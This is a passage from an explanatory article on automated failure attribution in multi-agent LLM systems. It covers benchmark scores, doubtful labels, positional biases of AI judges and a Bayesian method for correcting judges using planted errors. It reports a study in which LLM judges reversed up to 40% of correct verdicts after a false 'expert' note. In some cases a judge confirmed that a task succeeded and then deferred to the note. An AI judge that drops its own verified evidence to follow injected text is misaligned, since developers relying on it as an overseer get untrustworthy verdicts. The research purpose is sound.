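On the short logs, reading everything at once did worse than chance, and without the answer none of the methods beat chance. The best score for the fixed team amounts to about five of its 58 logs. Reading everything at once identified the responsible agent in just over half of the logs, more than any other method. Showing the answer helped the other two methods on short logs but made little difference on long ones.

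The prompt caused some of these failures. Ma and colleagues numbered the steps and briefly restated the annotators' instructions, which raised GPT-4o's score on the fixed team from 6% to 24% when it read the whole log.

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra scored 52.4% on the new teams and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.3% on the fixed team. These are the best of the recent results compared here, although both developers have since released newer models. Judging by the percentages, the test seems to have included only about 28 of the fixed team's logs, so one log changes that score by almost four points.

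A model may also contain more information about the mistake than its answer shows. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small model, Qwen 7B, as it read the logs. The model's own answers were right for 12.7% of the logs from the new teams and none of the logs from the fixed team, while the classifier was right for 47.6% and 28.6%. But the classifier was trained on human labels, so it may have learned any biases in them.

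Doubtful labels limit what we can conclude from these scores. Ma and colleagues rechecked 29 of the labels and considered 14 of them uncertain. In seven of the uncertain cases, they found no clear error at the labeled step. GPT-5 matched 53% of the labels they trusted but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

Matching other judges is also different from finding a useful repair. In the simulated store, GPT-6 Astra had the highest agreement with the other models on which step to choose, but ranked only eighth for causal repair.

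### Whether models share people's tendencies

A language model learns from human writing, so it could plausibly pick up the human tendency to blame later steps, but the evidence is mixed. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that a GPT-4o judge tended to choose an early mistake when the reference label marked a late one. The failures came from simulated airline and retail service, where agents often gave up before finishing the task.

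Much of this apparent primacy effect comes from how the reference label was defined. The label was the step after which success had become impossible. Replay found such a step in only 66 of 596 failures from one agent. In the others, the agent could still have succeeded when it stopped, so by convention the label went to the point where it gave up. On three sets of these failures, a rule that always named the last step, regardless of what the agent had done, was right 67% to 96% of the time. An open model, Mistral-Small-24B, matched 41% of the labels on one airline set and 5% on another. Explaining the convention in the judge's prompt raised these scores to 85% and 31%.

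A different kind of automated judge tends to pick a step that comes after the real mistake. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) score each step from a language model's internal activity. Later steps can look worse because they inherit an earlier mistake. For example, a wrong click may lead to many failed attempts to get back to the right page, and a method that scores each step separately may pick one of those attempts instead of the click.

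Their method, SOAP, corrects for this by adding to each step's suspicion score a share of the average score of the later steps that depend on it. It estimates which steps depend on which from the model's attention, a measure of how strongly the model draws on earlier text. The last step gets no addition, since nothing follows it. With a 9-billion-parameter model, SOAP found 47.6% of the labeled steps for the new teams in Who&When and 34.5% for the fixed team.

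The late scores resemble a human recency effect but have a different source. Here a late step looks bad because it inherited an error, whereas in the coin toss people blamed the second player even though neither player had made a mistake.

A judge's verdict can depend as much on what the judge is told about an attempt as on the order of the steps. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four language models tools to check whether an agent had completed its task. They then added a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the attempt and reached the opposite verdict. The note led the models to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the model and the type of task.

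In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, but then deferred to a false note of failure and failed the agent. For the two Claude models, 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals followed this pattern, in which the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. False notes of failure did more damage than false notes of success on four of the five sets of tasks.

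These verdicts were about whole attempts, so the experiment doesn't show that a note would move blame from one step to another. Deferring to an expert is also different from outcome bias, because a real result is true and can be useful evidence. Still, if a developer wants a judge to check earlier verdicts independently, she should not show it those verdicts.

The bias of an automated judge therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the definition of the step to blame, so a developer has to measure it for the judge she plans to use.

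### Measuring a judge with planted errors

One way to measure a judge's bias is to plant errors at known steps. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in whole answers instead. Five language models reviewed restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke one of the user's requirements. The models caught at least 99% of the planted errors, but they differed greatly in how often they rejected correct answers. The worst model rejected 58% of correct answers when it saw only the recommendation, and 96% when it also saw a detailed account of the checking. A test with only wrong answers would have missed this, so a test of step labels also needs attempts without errors.

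A developer could start with successful attempts, insert an error at a chosen step and let the agent continue. She would keep the attempts that then failed, and use replay to confirm that undoing the error restores success. Judges would name the step at fault in each attempt without knowing where the error was. Their answers would show how often they blame each step when the error is at a given step.

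In the invented example below, an error can occur at any of three steps, and the judges lean toward the last one.

| True error | Judges name step 1 | Judges name step 2 | Judges name step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Step 2 | 5% | 65% | 30% |
| Step 3 | 4% | 6% | 90% |

Bayes' rule turns this table around, from how judges respond to a known error to where the error probably is when we know only their verdict:

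P(error at i, given verdict j) = P(error at i) × P(verdict j, given error at i) / P(verdict j)

Suppose there are 300 failures, with 100 errors at each of three steps. Judges name step 3 in 160 of them, of which 40 have the error at step 1, 30 at step 2 and 90 at step 3. A verdict of "step 3" is therefore right about 56% of the time, while the error is at step 1 in 25% of these cases and at step 2 in 19%. Verdicts of "step 1" and "step 2" are more reliable, at 85% and 80%, because these judges rarely name an early step by mistake.

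The developer can use these probabilities to divide the blame. For a verdict of "step 3", she would put 0.56 of the blame on step 3, 0.25 on step 1 and 0.19 on step 2. If she used the verdicts uncorrected, she would put 53% of all blame on step 3, although only a third of the errors occur there. The correction reduces step 3's share to a third.

The correction is less exact for individual failures. When the error is really at step 1, step 3 still gets 27% of the blame on average, down from 40%, so the agent could still learn to avoid a harmless last step.

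The result also depends on how common each error is. Suppose 60% of errors occur at step 1 and 20% at each of the others. When the judges name step 3, they are right only 37.5% of the time, and the error is at step 1 half the time, so the developer's best guess is step 1. She can estimate how common each error is from the verdicts. In this case, judges would name steps 1, 2 and 3 in about 32%, 20% and 48% of failures, and only one set of error rates fits both these shares and the table.

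A second judge helps if her mistakes are independent of the first judge's. In that case, if she errs as often as the first judge and both blame step 3, they are right 76% of the time. If both judges always make the same mistakes, they are right 56% of the time, the same as for one judge.

### When planted errors differ from real ones

All of this assumes judges respond to planted errors as they do to natural ones. Suppose natural errors are harder to spot, so judges blame step 3 for 70% of the errors made at step 1, instead of the 40% in the table. A verdict of "step 3" would then be right 47% of the time, but the developer would still believe it was right 56% of the time. She could check the assumption by replaying a sample of natural failures, using the same definition of the step to blame.

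Trajectories with planted errors also need to resemble those with natural errors in length and setting. The trajectories in Who&When Pro are too short to test how judges treat an error 50 steps from the end.

Long logs are also a problem, because a full table for 145 steps would have 21,025 entries. The developer would have to group steps by features that might affect judges, such as whether a step came early or late, was common or rare, or returned an error message. Even then, some combinations of features would have few examples.

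A model of human causal judgment could fill some of these gaps when the judges are people. In the earlier example, the counterfactual effect size model gave the early error a strength of 0.26 and the late error a strength of 0.94. If judges named steps in proportion to these strengths, they would choose the late error 78% of the time. The developer could count this prediction as ten observations. If judges then chose the late error in 12 of 20 real tests, her combined estimate would be (7.8 + 12) / 30 = 66%. Further tests would gradually outweigh the model's prediction.

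This use of the model is our own proposal. It could fail because the steps people name may not be the ones they rate as the strongest causes, and because the model predicts individuals poorly. The model also gives no reason to expect the same pattern from a language model.
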